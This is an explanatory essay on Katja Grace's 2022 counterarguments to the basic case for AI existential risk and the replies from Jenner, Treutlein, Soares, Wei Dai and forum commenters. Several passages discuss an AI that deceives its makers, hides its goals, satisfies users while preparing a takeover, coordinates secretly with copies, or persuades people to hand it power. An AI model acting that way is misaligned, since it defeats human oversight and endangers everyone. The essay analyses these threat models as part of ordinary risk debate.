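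Grace's fifth gap concerns a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. He wrote that leaving one ingredient out of a description of human values could make the result worthless. For example, an AI that did not understand boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that this shows the effect of omitting a component entirely, not of getting every component slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators do not make that kind of mistake. She showed eight computer-generated portraits, not specially selected, that all had noses, though she admitted to having once seen a face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and in 2009 writing the values down seemed closer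 to the plan. Grace suspected that people had remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion without revising it for deep learning, which can learn what faces look like better than a person can describe them.

Readers argued about this comparison at length. It works as a criticism of the example, since an omission is little evidence about small errors. It gives less support to the claim that *d* will be small, because people don't worry that an image generator secretly prefers some other kind of picture. The comparison applies only to an AI that is not an impostor, and Grace had left open how likely impostors are.

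The sixth gap is that an AI might not care about the distant future, and taking over the universe would take a long time. Grace compared an AI with short-term goals to a player in a timed game of chess, who would be foolish to stop and raise money for better training if they mainly wanted to win. She noted that people have goals for years ahead but seldom for a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to have very long-term goals. AI might acquire such goals by accident, but she did not think this was obvious. This gap is less reassuring if an AI could act fast. If it could seize power within a year, a goal with a five-year horizon would be long enough to give it a reason to do so.

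### Could AI overpower humanity?

Nine of the sixteen gaps are about the last step, and the first of these has the longest discussion in the list. Introductions to AI risk often begin by saying that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace thought this argument credited individual minds with the achievements of societies. In her view, human-level intelligence without a society would produce very little, about one piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge accumulated by millions of people, and from banks, trade and the internet, which let huge numbers of people cooperate.

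An AI could read what people have written, and Grace's best guess was that AIs would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She accepted that this might put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument implies. But her account changes the likely speed and route of a takeover. Someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace concluded that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons than a whole society is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

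Grace gave an exception in a footnote. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, they cannot solve it together either. The first AI to solve it would then be only slightly better than the best human, yet would surpass all of humanity. Her argument is therefore weaker where progress depends on one difficult insight than where many people can combine their efforts, as engineers and factory workers do.

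If power comes from dealing with society, it also depends on what society allows. People might not give AIs legal rights, jobs with authority or wages. AIs or their owners would mostly sell the AIs' intellectual work, and the owners would get the money. An AI would have no more reason to stockpile its own technology than a household has today. The AI might still gain influence in small ways, for instance by writing an advertisement that served its employer while slightly furthering its own aims. In Grace's sketch, AIs surpass the best human scientists but not the whole of society, and remain disadvantaged. She added that in the long run they might take power anyway if nothing else changed.

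Three shorter gaps suggest that the advantage of goal-directed AI could be modest. The first is that people will have AI too. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using the latest image generator. Grace used Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, but her argument did not require tools to be perfectly safe. It required only that a person with good tools be nearly as capable as an agent, which would reduce the pressure to hand over control. Agents would keep some advantages. An equivalent tool may be impossible to train, an agent can fit each small choice to the final aim, and using one's own ability is quicker than operating a device. But being good at mental arithmetic helps more with buying groceries than with making a large investment, for which anyone can fetch a calculator. Grace therefore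 thought that people with tools might keep up on important, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

The next gap is trust. If an AI is only slightly better at a job than a person with tools, an employer who cannot check the AI's values has a reason to choose the person, even if the AI is harmless. Grace treated this distrust as an additional reason to prefer people, which a large enough advantage in ability would outweigh.

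The third gap concerns headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, because good players already never lose. Fork design has little, since Grace reckoned that forks were already 95 per cent as good as they could be, and predicting the weather much further ahead may be impossible for anyone. There is probably plenty in tasks where speed of thought is the bottleneck, or where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. Competition is harder to classify. A better player can always beat a worse one, but if brilliant AI prosecutors faced equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, outcomes might not change. Grace guessed that there was a lot of headroom overall, so she thought this gap could probably be filled, though the basic case had not filled it.

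#### Intelligence as one advantage among several

Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, reputation and freedom from discrimination. Grace said the basic case assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh advantages in all of these, and she knew of no reason to believe it. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and MENSA, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

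She also wrote that people with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ. The same range appears in Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), a news release about research by Jay Zagorsky, in which each extra IQ point was associated with 202 to 616 dollars more income a year, or 6,060 to 18,480 dollars for thirty points. The incomes date from 2004, according to Scientific American. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, put the lower figure at 234 dollars a point, which would raise the bottom of the range to about 7,000 dollars. He also found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth. This supports Grace's argument more than the income figures do, since accumulated wealth is a better measure of power than a salary.

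More able people still do somewhat better in these data. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook chart of Zagorsky's 7,403 subjects, shows a moderate correlation of 0.30 between intelligence scores and later income. Grace acknowledged that elected representatives are also slightly more intelligent on average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians are more competent than the people they represent, even after allowing for family background.

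Grace used chess to argue that human abilities vary widely, in response to the objection that people are too similar for comparisons between them to show what a much larger advantage would do. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is *D* points ahead should score 10^(*D*/400) times as much as the opponent. She put the difference between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which implies a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Using guesses from a question-and-answer site, she put the difference between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers also took about four decades to get from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997. If other abilities vary as much as chess ability, the cleverest people already have a large advantage over others, yet they do not run the world.

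The estimate for random play is too imprecise to support much. The human range could be five times the distance from random to amateur play, or only about seven-tenths of it. More importantly, the objection is about how far AI could surpass people, and neither of Grace's figures measures that. She was right that intelligence does not automatically beat every other advantage, but evidence from within one species cannot show how large an advantage in intelligence would be enough to outweigh the others.

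In Grace's sketch for this gap, AIs cannot vote, own property or earn wages, and almost everyone distrusts them. They are also very persuasive, and there is a constant risk that people will believe their claims to be an oppressed minority and hand them power.

#### The cost of taking over the world

Grace wrote that she wanted some good romance and did not think taking over the universe was the best way to get it. She argued that controlling the universe might help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take enormous amounts of both, so the idea is laughable for nearly every human goal. AIs might find it easier, since they could be better placed to kill everyone and survive the end of civilisation, but she questioned whether it would be easier by enough to make it the best plan for most goals.

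The answer depends on how much an AI could achieve without a takeover. Suppose an AI could achieve 70 per cent of its goal by ordinary means and all of it by taking over, but people would shut it down and leave it with nothing if it tried and failed. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. But if its goal has no natural limit, and a takeover would achieve a million times as much as ordinary work, a chance of just over one in a million is enough. Grace's objection is therefore good against modest goals but weak against unlimited ones. Her example is an AI that tries to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People end up buying incredible amounts from Amazon and wondering whether it is too much, but murder never seems the best strategy.

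#### Quantity, speed and vague terms

Whether AIs can take over also depends on how much thinking they do in total. Grace observed that they probably could not take over if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations. The basic case leaves open which to expect. Only some of this thinking would go into a takeover. Suppose AI does a tenth of the world's mental work, a fifth of that is goal-directed, a tenth of the goal-directed part serves the AIs' own goals, and a tenth of that goes into gaining power. Then only 0.02 per cent of the world's mental work is going into an AI takeover, and people have time to notice and respond.

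This usefully corrects arguments that treat "superhuman AI" as a single event. But the small fractions are reassuring only if they stay small. If many copies of one system share a hidden aim, they could all switch to pursuing it at once. In Grace's sketch, AI does most of the world's mental work within several decades, so the protection comes from the experience people gain in the meantime.

In the gap about speed, Grace repeated her 2018 position that nobody had given a strong reason to expect very fast progress around human level. She added that technology already helps people improve technology without any explosion, so identifying a feedback loop does not show that it is fast. She also thought it unlikely at first sight that any AI would rapidly destroy the world, because nothing had ever done so. That is weak evidence, since no creature more intelligent than humans has ever existed.

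The last of the nine is that words such as "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" are vague. Control may not be zero-sum, for instance, though the basic case seems to assume that people lose whatever control AIs gain. Grace guessed that the argument would survive careful definitions of these terms, and she did not pursue the matter. If she was wrong, people may come to see AI risk as they now see the "population bomb", a problem that seemed compelling in the abstract but did not arrive as predicted.

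### The argument about corporations

Grace's final objection applies to the whole argument. She copied out the basic case and replaced AI systems with corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed corporations make money. Their goals are bad by human standards, because nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. A company that pursues only revenue may be useful until it has enough influence to harm society. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so they should take control of the future. Yet hardly anybody thinks corporations will make the universe worthless. A reader pointed out under *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that the AI researcher Stuart Russell had already made the comparison in his book *Human Compatible*.

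Some of the reasons to fear AI do not apply to corporations, which are not trained by machine learning, for example, but Grace thought these reasons were not essential. She also anticipated the replies that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, that they are not intelligent enough, and that they are not coherent enough. Any of these may be true, but then the case for fearing AI depends partly on AI being different in that respect, and she had not included any such condition in her version of the basic case.

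Comparing AI with corporations is a sound way to find a missing premise, and a reader can accept that without concluding that AI will be no worse than Walmart. Someone who repairs the argument by saying that AI will be more coherent than a corporation has to show how much more coherent, which leads back to Grace's first two gaps. If the repair is that AI will be more intelligent, they have to show that enough intelligence outweighs everything else. Grace illustrates the objection with something like the current world, in which corporations seek power and cause problems, but organised groups of people mostly keep those problems under control.

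### How far the gaps are independent

Grace concluded that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not "see how one would come to think it was overwhelmingly likely". She called this her current guess, made before she had read other people's arguments and weighed everything carefully, and gave no probability.

A list of sixteen gaps seems to support the second half of that conclusion simply by being long. Since the basic case needs all its steps, one unfillable gap may be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each gap has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If the sixteen are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^16, or about 19 per cent. But many of the gaps depend on the same facts. Sorting them by what keeps people safe in each of Grace's sketches gives roughly five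 groups:

| What keeps people safe | Gaps in the basic case |
|---|---|
| AIs have little drive to seize control | Ambiguous goal-directedness; unmeasured forces towards it; short-term goals; the cost of a takeover |
| AIs want nearly what people want | Tolerable differences in values; small errors in training; value less fragile than Yudkowsky argued |
| AIs are too weak, at least for a time | Collective human success; people with tools; trust; headroom; other advantages than intelligence; quantity of AI labour; speed of progress |
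| The worry rested on a confusion | Vague concepts |
| Organised people can restrain powerful systems | Corporations |

If a reader counts five independent groups instead of sixteen independent gaps, and gives each group the same 10 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe, the chance that none of them prevents it rises to 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The percentages are made up, but they show how much the reader's conclusion can depend on this choice.

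The third group is the largest and the most fragile. A single development, such as an AI that improved itself very quickly, could remove several of its protections at once. Grace also describes some of them as temporary. They give people more time, and whether that prevents a catastrophe depends on how people use it.

The groups are also linked. An AI that successfully hides goals of its own would defeat the hope that its values are close to human ones, and would also get past employers who would refuse to use a system they distrusted. But one gap can hold where another fails. If AIs have bad goals and everyone can see it, people have reason to withhold power from them, and if AIs seem trustworthy because their goals really are good, trusting them does little harm. The danger is greatest when an AI seems trustworthy but is not, and Grace's list leaves open how often training would produce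 such an AI.

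## The replies of October 2022 and the months after

Grace's list drew at least 124 comments on LessWrong after she posted it there on 14 October 2022. Much of the thread was about her comparison between faces and human values, but readers also discussed goal-directedness, AI's power and the argument about corporations. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein posted the fullest reply five days later, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), which went through the list point by point. They argued that most of the gaps either had answers elsewhere or disappeared under a slightly different version of the basic case. They claimed no new ideas and only wanted to collect the existing answers in one place.

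Jenner and Treutlein claimed only that AI development will probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually if it continues without big advances in alignment. They set aside how hard alignment is, when the catastrophe might come, and whether someone might solve the problem without help from longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. Grace had defined superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Because their claim was about what would happen eventually, Jenner and Treutlein asked instead whether AI would ever be able to disempower humanity if people kept improving it.

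### Whether AI must be a maximiser to be dangerous

The first gap Grace saw in the argument was that the goal-directedness people have reason to expect may be weaker than the kind that makes most goals deadly. Jenner and Treutlein tried to make the case without assuming the stronger kind. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works inside. They argued that people will build such systems because they want things done. Their definition also covers an oracle that only suggests plans, because they counted the AI and the people who carry out its plans as one system.

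A definition this loose covers some harmless machines, so Jenner and Treutlein attributed the danger to the difficulty of the objective. They agreed that a weak pseudo-agent could safely drive a car from one place to another. But if the objective is something humanity currently cannot do, they argued, any system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do so. They expected most of those ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

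The first half of this is nearly a tautology, as they said, but the second half is not. A chess program finds moves that no grandmaster would have found, but it only makes moves on the board. A program that predicts protein shapes can do what no biologist could and leave the rest to biologists. New routes are dangerous when the system searches among plans for acting on the world at large, which a hard objective does not always require. Jenner and Treutlein could answer that the biologists and their program form a single system. But that system includes people who can reject a bad plan, which is the safeguard Karnofsky hoped for in 2012 when he wrote about tools. The argument then depends on Yudkowsky's reply to him, that people may be unable to tell a bad plan from a good one.

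Jenner and Treutlein granted that safe routes to difficult objectives probably exist, but objected that nobody knows how to make an AI take them. They pointed out that training AI to achieve objectives routinely produces unintended side effects. This is a better argument than the one from definitions, and it is strongest for open-ended objectives such as preventing all disease, one of their examples.

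Jenner and Treutlein also had to explain why people would pursue such objectives if the results kept getting worse. Part of their answer was competition. An AI that places political advertisements might be good enough to win an election and still be too weak to threaten anyone, but winning gets harder once the other party has a powerful advertising AI too. Grace had suggested that customers would avoid systems that caused too many accidents. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that people would not knowingly build an AI that led to disaster, but argued that they might do so unknowingly. People might fail to notice that outcomes were getting worse, or alignment methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

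A commenter on the list put the second possibility more sharply, arguing that a utility maximiser that understood its situation would work out what its users expected, satisfy them while it prepared to take over, and strike without warning. Customers would therefore never see the moderate destruction that Grace expected to put them off. This is the best reply to that part of her argument, though it assumes an AI that is already good at scheming. Cruder systems would presumably come first and have visible accidents, and people may or may not be able to learn enough from those. Jenner and Treutlein thought that correction by trial and error would probably stop working too early, but they acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree.

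Several readers argued that strongly goal-directed systems would dominate even if most AI systems pursued goals only weakly. One wrote that if designs vary at all, selection will favour the variants that pursue goals more strongly, even among robots like Grace's household robot made of reflexes. Another inferred from Grace's own account that more goal-directed systems would be more capable and would therefore dominate the future, however rare they were. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote more briefly that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". He was answering Ronny Fernandez, who had earlier replied to Shah's essay on coherence and had asked Soares on Twitter for his view of the list. A commenter copied the answer into the thread.

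Grace's second gap was the lack of any measurement of this pressure, and none of these readers supplied one. Selection favours whatever customers and regulators reward, which might be predictability. One reader tried to settle the matter by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes any highly intelligent AI goal-directed. This only renames the alternative, because people may still prefer very useful programs that do not count as intelligent in this sense, if they can build them.

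In a different reply, a commenter argued, without relying on a general trend, that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely it is that one of them will build a system with a zealous drive to control the universe. If, for illustration, fifty groups each had an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The milder systems would then have to stop the zealous one. The commenter saw the beginnings of a contradiction in calling the milder systems safe because they do not plan far ahead, while relying on them to foresee and block whatever the zealous one might try.

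The two hopes are partly compatible. Many limited systems under human direction might notice one system gathering resources, just as police can catch criminals more ambitious than they are. But the argument seriously weakens the comfort Grace took from a world in which strongly agentic systems are a small part of the economy, because their share matters less than whether the rest of the economy can contain them.

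Grace had also described a creature that has circular preferences among fruits and fails to make them consistent. A commenter replied that an AI that wanted the fruits only as a means to something else could easily fix such preferences by looking up the fruits' prices. He added that people are worried about the most capable AI, which would hardly fail at such a simple task. His method works for anything with a market price, but it does not help a creature that values the fruits for themselves, as Grace's example allows.

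On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter rejected the idea that an AI must be a "dangerous maximiser" before it can disempower people. Humans are not maximisers, yet they have wiped out many species and probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. Human groups have fought wars and committed genocide against each other, and governments have oppressed their own populations. These examples show that ordinary goal-directedness is enough for atrocities when groups compete and one is much stronger, but they do not establish that AI systems would have comparable interests of their own, and a weak pseudo-agent might not.

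### How much power AI could gain

Nine of the sixteen gaps concerned AI's ability to take over, and Jenner and Treutlein declined to answer them one by one. Most of the nine suggest that an AI slightly more capable than one person might not be a great danger to everybody. This hardly matters in Jenner and Treutlein's version of the argument, because people will go on to build stronger systems. They did answer the gap about headroom. They wrote that the argument needs plenty of room for improvement in some valuable tasks, though not in most tasks, so that people have a reason to build powerful AI. It also needs AI to become better at taking over the world than people are at preventing it.

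This reply changes the question from whether AI could take over to when. That is fair to the basic case, whose defenders seldom meant that the first AI to surpass someone like von Neumann would rule the world. It is less fair to Grace, who had said in some of her sketches that AIs might take power in the long run. She thought a slow and limited advantage would give people time, so anyone answering her has to explain what people would do with that time and why it would not be enough.

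The first long commenter under the *Response* wrote that some AI may be capable enough to take over the world of 2022, but that the capability needed for a takeover will rise over time. People will get better at aligning and controlling AI as they gain experience, the commenter argued, and may use some AI systems to keep others in check. An AI in that world might do best by working for people in a market economy, where people own most of the property.

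The commenter illustrated the point with soldiers. For much of history, a trained soldier with a sword and shield was only a little stronger than a civilian, and a small group of civilians could beat him. Guns, cannons and missiles have since made each soldier far more powerful, so by Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. The idea has some historical basis, since the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably have done the same. But a lone soldier today cannot take over even a small city, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. The nearest thing is a military coup, which requires many soldiers to conspire and often fails because people who are breaking one set of promises have trouble trusting each other.

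The analogy shifts the dispute from how strong one AI is to whether many AIs would act together. The commenter thought they might, especially if they were copies of one another, but noted that coordination is difficult and secret coordination is harder still. He concluded that safety research that makes AI systems more cooperative could help or hurt, because more cooperative systems could also conspire more easily.

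One of the two authors agreed that the *Response* had not addressed this well, and gave other reasons to worry. He argued that if AI improves extremely fast, there will be no long period in which it works within human institutions. The soldier argument is therefore reassuring only if takeoff is slow, and someone who gives a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance can apply it to at most 70 per cent of the possibilities. He did not claim to have an airtight argument for a fast takeoff, and for a compact case he preferred to rely on the gradual loss of control that Christiano had described in 2019. In that scenario, AIs might obey the law and kill nobody, and people might own the whole economy on paper, but they would find it harder and harder to get what they want.

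The commenter was not sure that this would be worse than the present. People already deal with companies and nation states smarter than they are, and sometimes buy a bad product because of clever marketing, yet they live far better than people did in the Stone Age, who had more direct control over their lives. He accepted that much future value might be lost. A total utilitarian, who adds up all the well-being there will ever be, might see little difference between human extinction and a future slightly better than 2022, because both fall so far short of what is possible. The two outcomes are very different under many other ethical views, and he did not want to equate them.

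The author answered that the trend might reverse. Pursuing a crude target such as sales or clicks more intensely may help people up to a point and hurt them beyond it. Highly persuasive AI might arrive alongside AI that guards people against persuasion and writes honest reviews, and nobody knows whether the two would balance. Both ended this part of the exchange less certain than the *Response* had sounded. They agreed that much depends on whether people can use AI to supervise AI as it grows stronger, and that neither the list nor the *Response* had shown whether they can.

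Another commenter under the *Response* thought Jenner and Treutlein had answered the wrong claim. In the commenter's view, they took Grace to be arguing that things will go well if AI never becomes dangerously capable, when her points better supported the claim that things will go well if AI progresses slowly. The author replied that he had found no argument in her post for why slow progress makes people safe, since an AI that deceives its makers can do so however slowly AI progresses. He was mostly right, because Grace often described what slow progress would look like and left readers to infer that people would cope.

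In the thread on the list itself, readers tried to fill particular gaps in the argument about power. One, who put the chance of doom at about 45 per cent, found parts A and B, on goal-directedness and bad goals, largely convincing but could not accept part C, on power. He imagined a mind that could solve problems as well as a clever person, but a thousand times faster and without boredom, fatigue or moral scruples. He thought it might not be able to rebuild modern technology from the Stone Age within thirty years, because it would have to handle so many physical materials, but he would worry very much about one that started in the modern world.

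Another reader observed that speed also weakens Grace's comparison with the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project. A hundred copies of an AI, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would do as much thinking as a hundred thousand people. But they could not pour concrete or get experiments to finish any faster, and much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building enormous plants. Her comparison is a good warning about a single AI at human speed, but it does not apply well to what a company could run in a data centre.

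Soares replied to this part that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells from genetic instructions, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". If tiny machines can build almost everything in the living world, an AI that was good enough at molecular design might gain astonishing powers mainly by thinking. Ribosomes do show that such machines are possible, but they evolved through an immense number of real-world trials, so they are poor evidence that an AI could design something similar without running many experiments of its own. A commenter on medicine disagreed with Grace in the same way, on a smaller scale. In one of her sketches, science speeds up only where thought was the main obstacle, and she gave medicine as an exception. He thought that enough simulation, like that done by DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, might produce drugs far better than any that exist.

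One reader cited chess against the hope that people with good tools could keep pace with AI agents. About two decades after a computer first beat the best human player, a person working with a chess program no longer had any advantage over the program alone. The reader added that people are likely to make such a team worse. This is evidence against a permanent partnership between people and AI, but chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so there is no doubt that the program has the right goal. Two decades is also long enough for institutions to change a great deal.

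A more technical complaint was that Grace used "competence" in two senses. When she argued that intelligence does not beat other advantages, she mostly meant general intelligence, and her evidence was about IQ. When she argued that human abilities vary widely, she used chess ratings, which depend more on practice. The reader said that she should choose one meaning, and that the relevant skill does bring huge advantages in real life. He was right about the inconsistency. It does not affect her evidence that a high IQ brings only modest rewards, but it means that the chess ratings do not show that human intelligence varies widely.

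### Replies about corporations

Some readers thought Grace's last objection was unfair. One commenter complained that she had written a version of the basic case that omitted the ways AI differs from a corporation, and then faulted the argument for omitting them. He thought the most important difference was coordination, since the parts of an AI might share information far faster and more fully than employees can. He wrote that a company with such unity of purpose would be terrifying, and imagined Elon Musk as the head of a hive mind of everyone connected with Tesla.

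Jenner and Treutlein relied on the same difference. A corporation consists of fairly few people, who only partly share its aims and lose much effort to coordination, so it has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, whereas AI might have one. Soares agreed that people cannot combine into a superintelligent company, and added that if they could, he would want someone to give the company good values first.

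These replies identify a relevant difference. They also show that Grace's exercise worked, because the repaired argument depends on a further claim that AI systems will be much better coordinated than organisations of people, or that their abilities will grow without the limits that hold organisations back. That claim needs a defence, and the commenter who brought up soldiers had just questioned part of it.

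Other readers accepted the parallel with corporations but used it to support the case for AI risk. One asked readers to imagine a person five hundred years ago who opposed corporations because they would be misaligned with humanity and would eventually destroy life on Earth. The commenter wrote that this person seems to have been right, since corporations are now developing AI fastest. Another reader made the same point more briefly by asking who was building superintelligence. Jenner and Treutlein said in a footnote that economic competition alone might lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than advances in AI.

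The reply about AI companies does not quite defend the original argument. In that reply, corporations are dangerous because they may build AI, so someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has no new reason to change their mind. The reply does undermine Grace's sketch of a world in which organised people mostly keep corporations under control. If companies are in fact taking a large risk with everybody's lives, people control them less well than the sketch suggests.

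### Would a good outcome last?

Wei Dai made the most general criticism of the list. He asked readers to take each of Grace's sketches of a world where a gap matters, ask whether that world would be secure against existential catastrophe, and write down the obstacles that remained. He suggested that this might produce another long list, and that someone reading it might come to see catastrophe as overwhelmingly likely. His own estimate of the risk was 80 per cent.

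The exercise shows that many of the sketches describe worlds that have avoided catastrophe so far but might not always do so. In the one about distrusted but very persuasive AIs, for example, the AIs might at any time talk people into handing over power. Another commenter had raised a similar objection to Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which considers whether a catastrophe will happen. He thought people would estimate a higher risk if they instead asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

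The obstacles on such a list may well be correlated, however. Suppose there are ten and humanity has an 85 per cent chance of overcoming each. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent, which happens to match Wei Dai's figure. If a single breakthrough would deal with all ten, the chance is still 85 per cent. The same difficulty applies in reverse to Grace's sixteen gaps, which make catastrophe look unlikely because many things must go wrong for it to happen.

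Jenner and Treutlein had framed part of their reply around reaching a permanently secure state. A commenter pointed out that this standard is stricter than necessary, because people only need the risk to fall quickly enough. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in every century forever, catastrophe is certain in the end. But if the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 per cent, although no century is perfectly safe. One of the authors agreed that this was a weakness of the *Response*, and suspected that he could restate most of its arguments without assuming a secure state.

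That concession weakens Wei Dai's question, but it is still a good one. A defender of one of Grace's benign worlds should be able to explain why its dangers would shrink, even without having to show that it is safe forever. Grace rarely gives such an explanation in her sketches.

### What readers made of the list as a whole

One commenter thought eight of the gaps, half the list, were the best: ambiguous goal-directedness, short-term goals, trust, headroom, the advantages other than intelligence, the speed of progress, vague concepts and corporations. He found none of them devastating. He also admitted he was unsure what Grace meant by the first, which he took to mean that AI might imitate more than it optimises. His confusion suggests that some readers judged this gap, on which much of part A depends, without taking in her distinction between a maximiser and a weak pseudo-agent.

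The list made another reader more worried. He had not read any counterarguments before and had expected stronger ones. His reaction would have been sensible if the list had been the best an opposing side could offer, but Grace had not surveyed the literature and did not belong to an opposing side. To test the basic case against its strongest critics, a reader would have needed other sources as well.

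Several people particularly liked the sketches of what the world might look like if a gap in the case mattered. One often read them before the arguments they illustrated, and another enjoyed imagining so many unorthodox futures. Wei Dai also used the sketches to argue against her.

Fernandez discussed the list at length with the forecaster Ege Erdil, and a third person recorded the conversation and later published a transcript on the forums. Fernandez did not know then that anyone would publish it, though both men consented afterwards. The transcript is therefore an unusual record of how people in this community discuss such doubts when they are not writing for votes. Its most widely repeated point was about faces and human values.

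### Grace's interviews and the case for slowing down

More than a year before the list, Grace discussed arguments for AI catastrophe and their counterarguments with Daniel Filan (2021) in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk research. They also covered coherence arguments and what she thought researchers in the field were doing wrong. A newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum later carried a summary of the list, an interview with Grace about it and a recommendation of Jenner and Treutlein's reply.

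In December 2022, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear AI had been too quick to dismiss deliberately building it more slowly. She pointed out that societies already hold back some valuable technologies, such as human cloning. She also doubted that AI developers were in a simple arms race where each must hurry because the others will, since winning is worth little if the AI kills the winner. Human cloning is an easy case, though, because no company was earning billions from it when governments restricted it.

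Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up* covered both the essay and the list in one podcast interview. Grace's doubts about the argument for catastrophe are consistent with her recommendation to slow down if a danger can justify caution without being likely. She had called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, and a person who puts that risk at 10 per cent may want more time for much the same reasons as Wei Dai, who put it at 80 per cent. More time would also help to fill some of the gaps in the argument, since people could watch how goal-directed AI systems become in practice before anyone builds one that could take over.

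## The dispute over whether values can be learned as faces

The longest argument under Grace's list was about her suggestion that AI might learn human values as well as it had learned faces, without leaving out anything as obvious as a nose. Soares answered, in a message that a commenter copied into the thread, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted that AIs could work out what a face is, but expected that an AI asked for the most face-like thing possible would produce something that did not look very human. He called this one of many objections, and also questioned whether anybody could aim an AI at a human concept at all.

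### Sampling a face and maximising a score

Grace's portraits came from a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. During training, the generator gets better at earning high scores as the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes. Afterwards, people usually set the discriminator aside and sample from the generator by running it on new random numbers. Each run produces one face from the range the generator has learned, so common kinds of face turn up more often than rare ones.

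Optimising against a learned score is a different procedure. The program starts with any picture and makes thousands of small changes to the pixels, each chosen to raise the discriminator's score. The discriminator has only learned to separate photographs from the fakes used in training, so it may give very high scores to patterns unlike either, and the search will find them. Google's DeepDream program of 2015 altered pictures in this way to strengthen an image classifier's responses, and it filled clouds with eyes and dogs' heads.

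One commenter thought Soares's demand was confused. The obvious candidate for a generator's most face-like picture is the one it produces from its most probable random input, in which every value is zero. The commenter posted such a picture from a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA, and it showed a normal face. Soares presumably meant the picture that maximises a discriminator's score, but the commenter pointed out that nobody uses face generators that way.

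Another reader defended Soares with the example of an essay. Somebody who wants to write a really good essay needs to be able to judge how good an essay is, even one unlike any that exists. Finding the most probable essay would not help. Each added word multiplies an essay's probability by a number below one, so the most probable essay is a single word. An AI that acts on a learned version of human values will look for the plan with the highest score, so the important question is what that plan is like.

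Grace's supporters restated her analogy in terms of two functions. One turns random noise into a realistic face. The other takes a prediction of how the world will turn out and scores it roughly as a human would. They argued that machine learning had produced the face function far more easily than Yudkowsky seemed to expect in 2009, so it could probably produce the scoring function too, and that neither function searches for a maximum. The defender of Soares agreed with the last point but thought it was irrelevant. People want to use the scoring function to choose futures, so it has to stay accurate while something else searches for high scores. On this view, a face generator should instead be compared to a program that produces typical futures, which would not help people pick a good one.

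The supporters also pointed to diffusion models, which many image generators used by 2022. These models start with noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges, and they can use more computation on a picture without drifting towards something grotesque. One commenter expected that planning systems could use the same techniques to choose among realistic plans instead of maximizing a single score.

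A reader on Soares's side thought the problem would come back in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The critic stays accurate only while people keep supplying labels. If they stop, the actor can find actions that fool the critic. The reader predicted that something similar would happen to faces if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, though he had not tried it.

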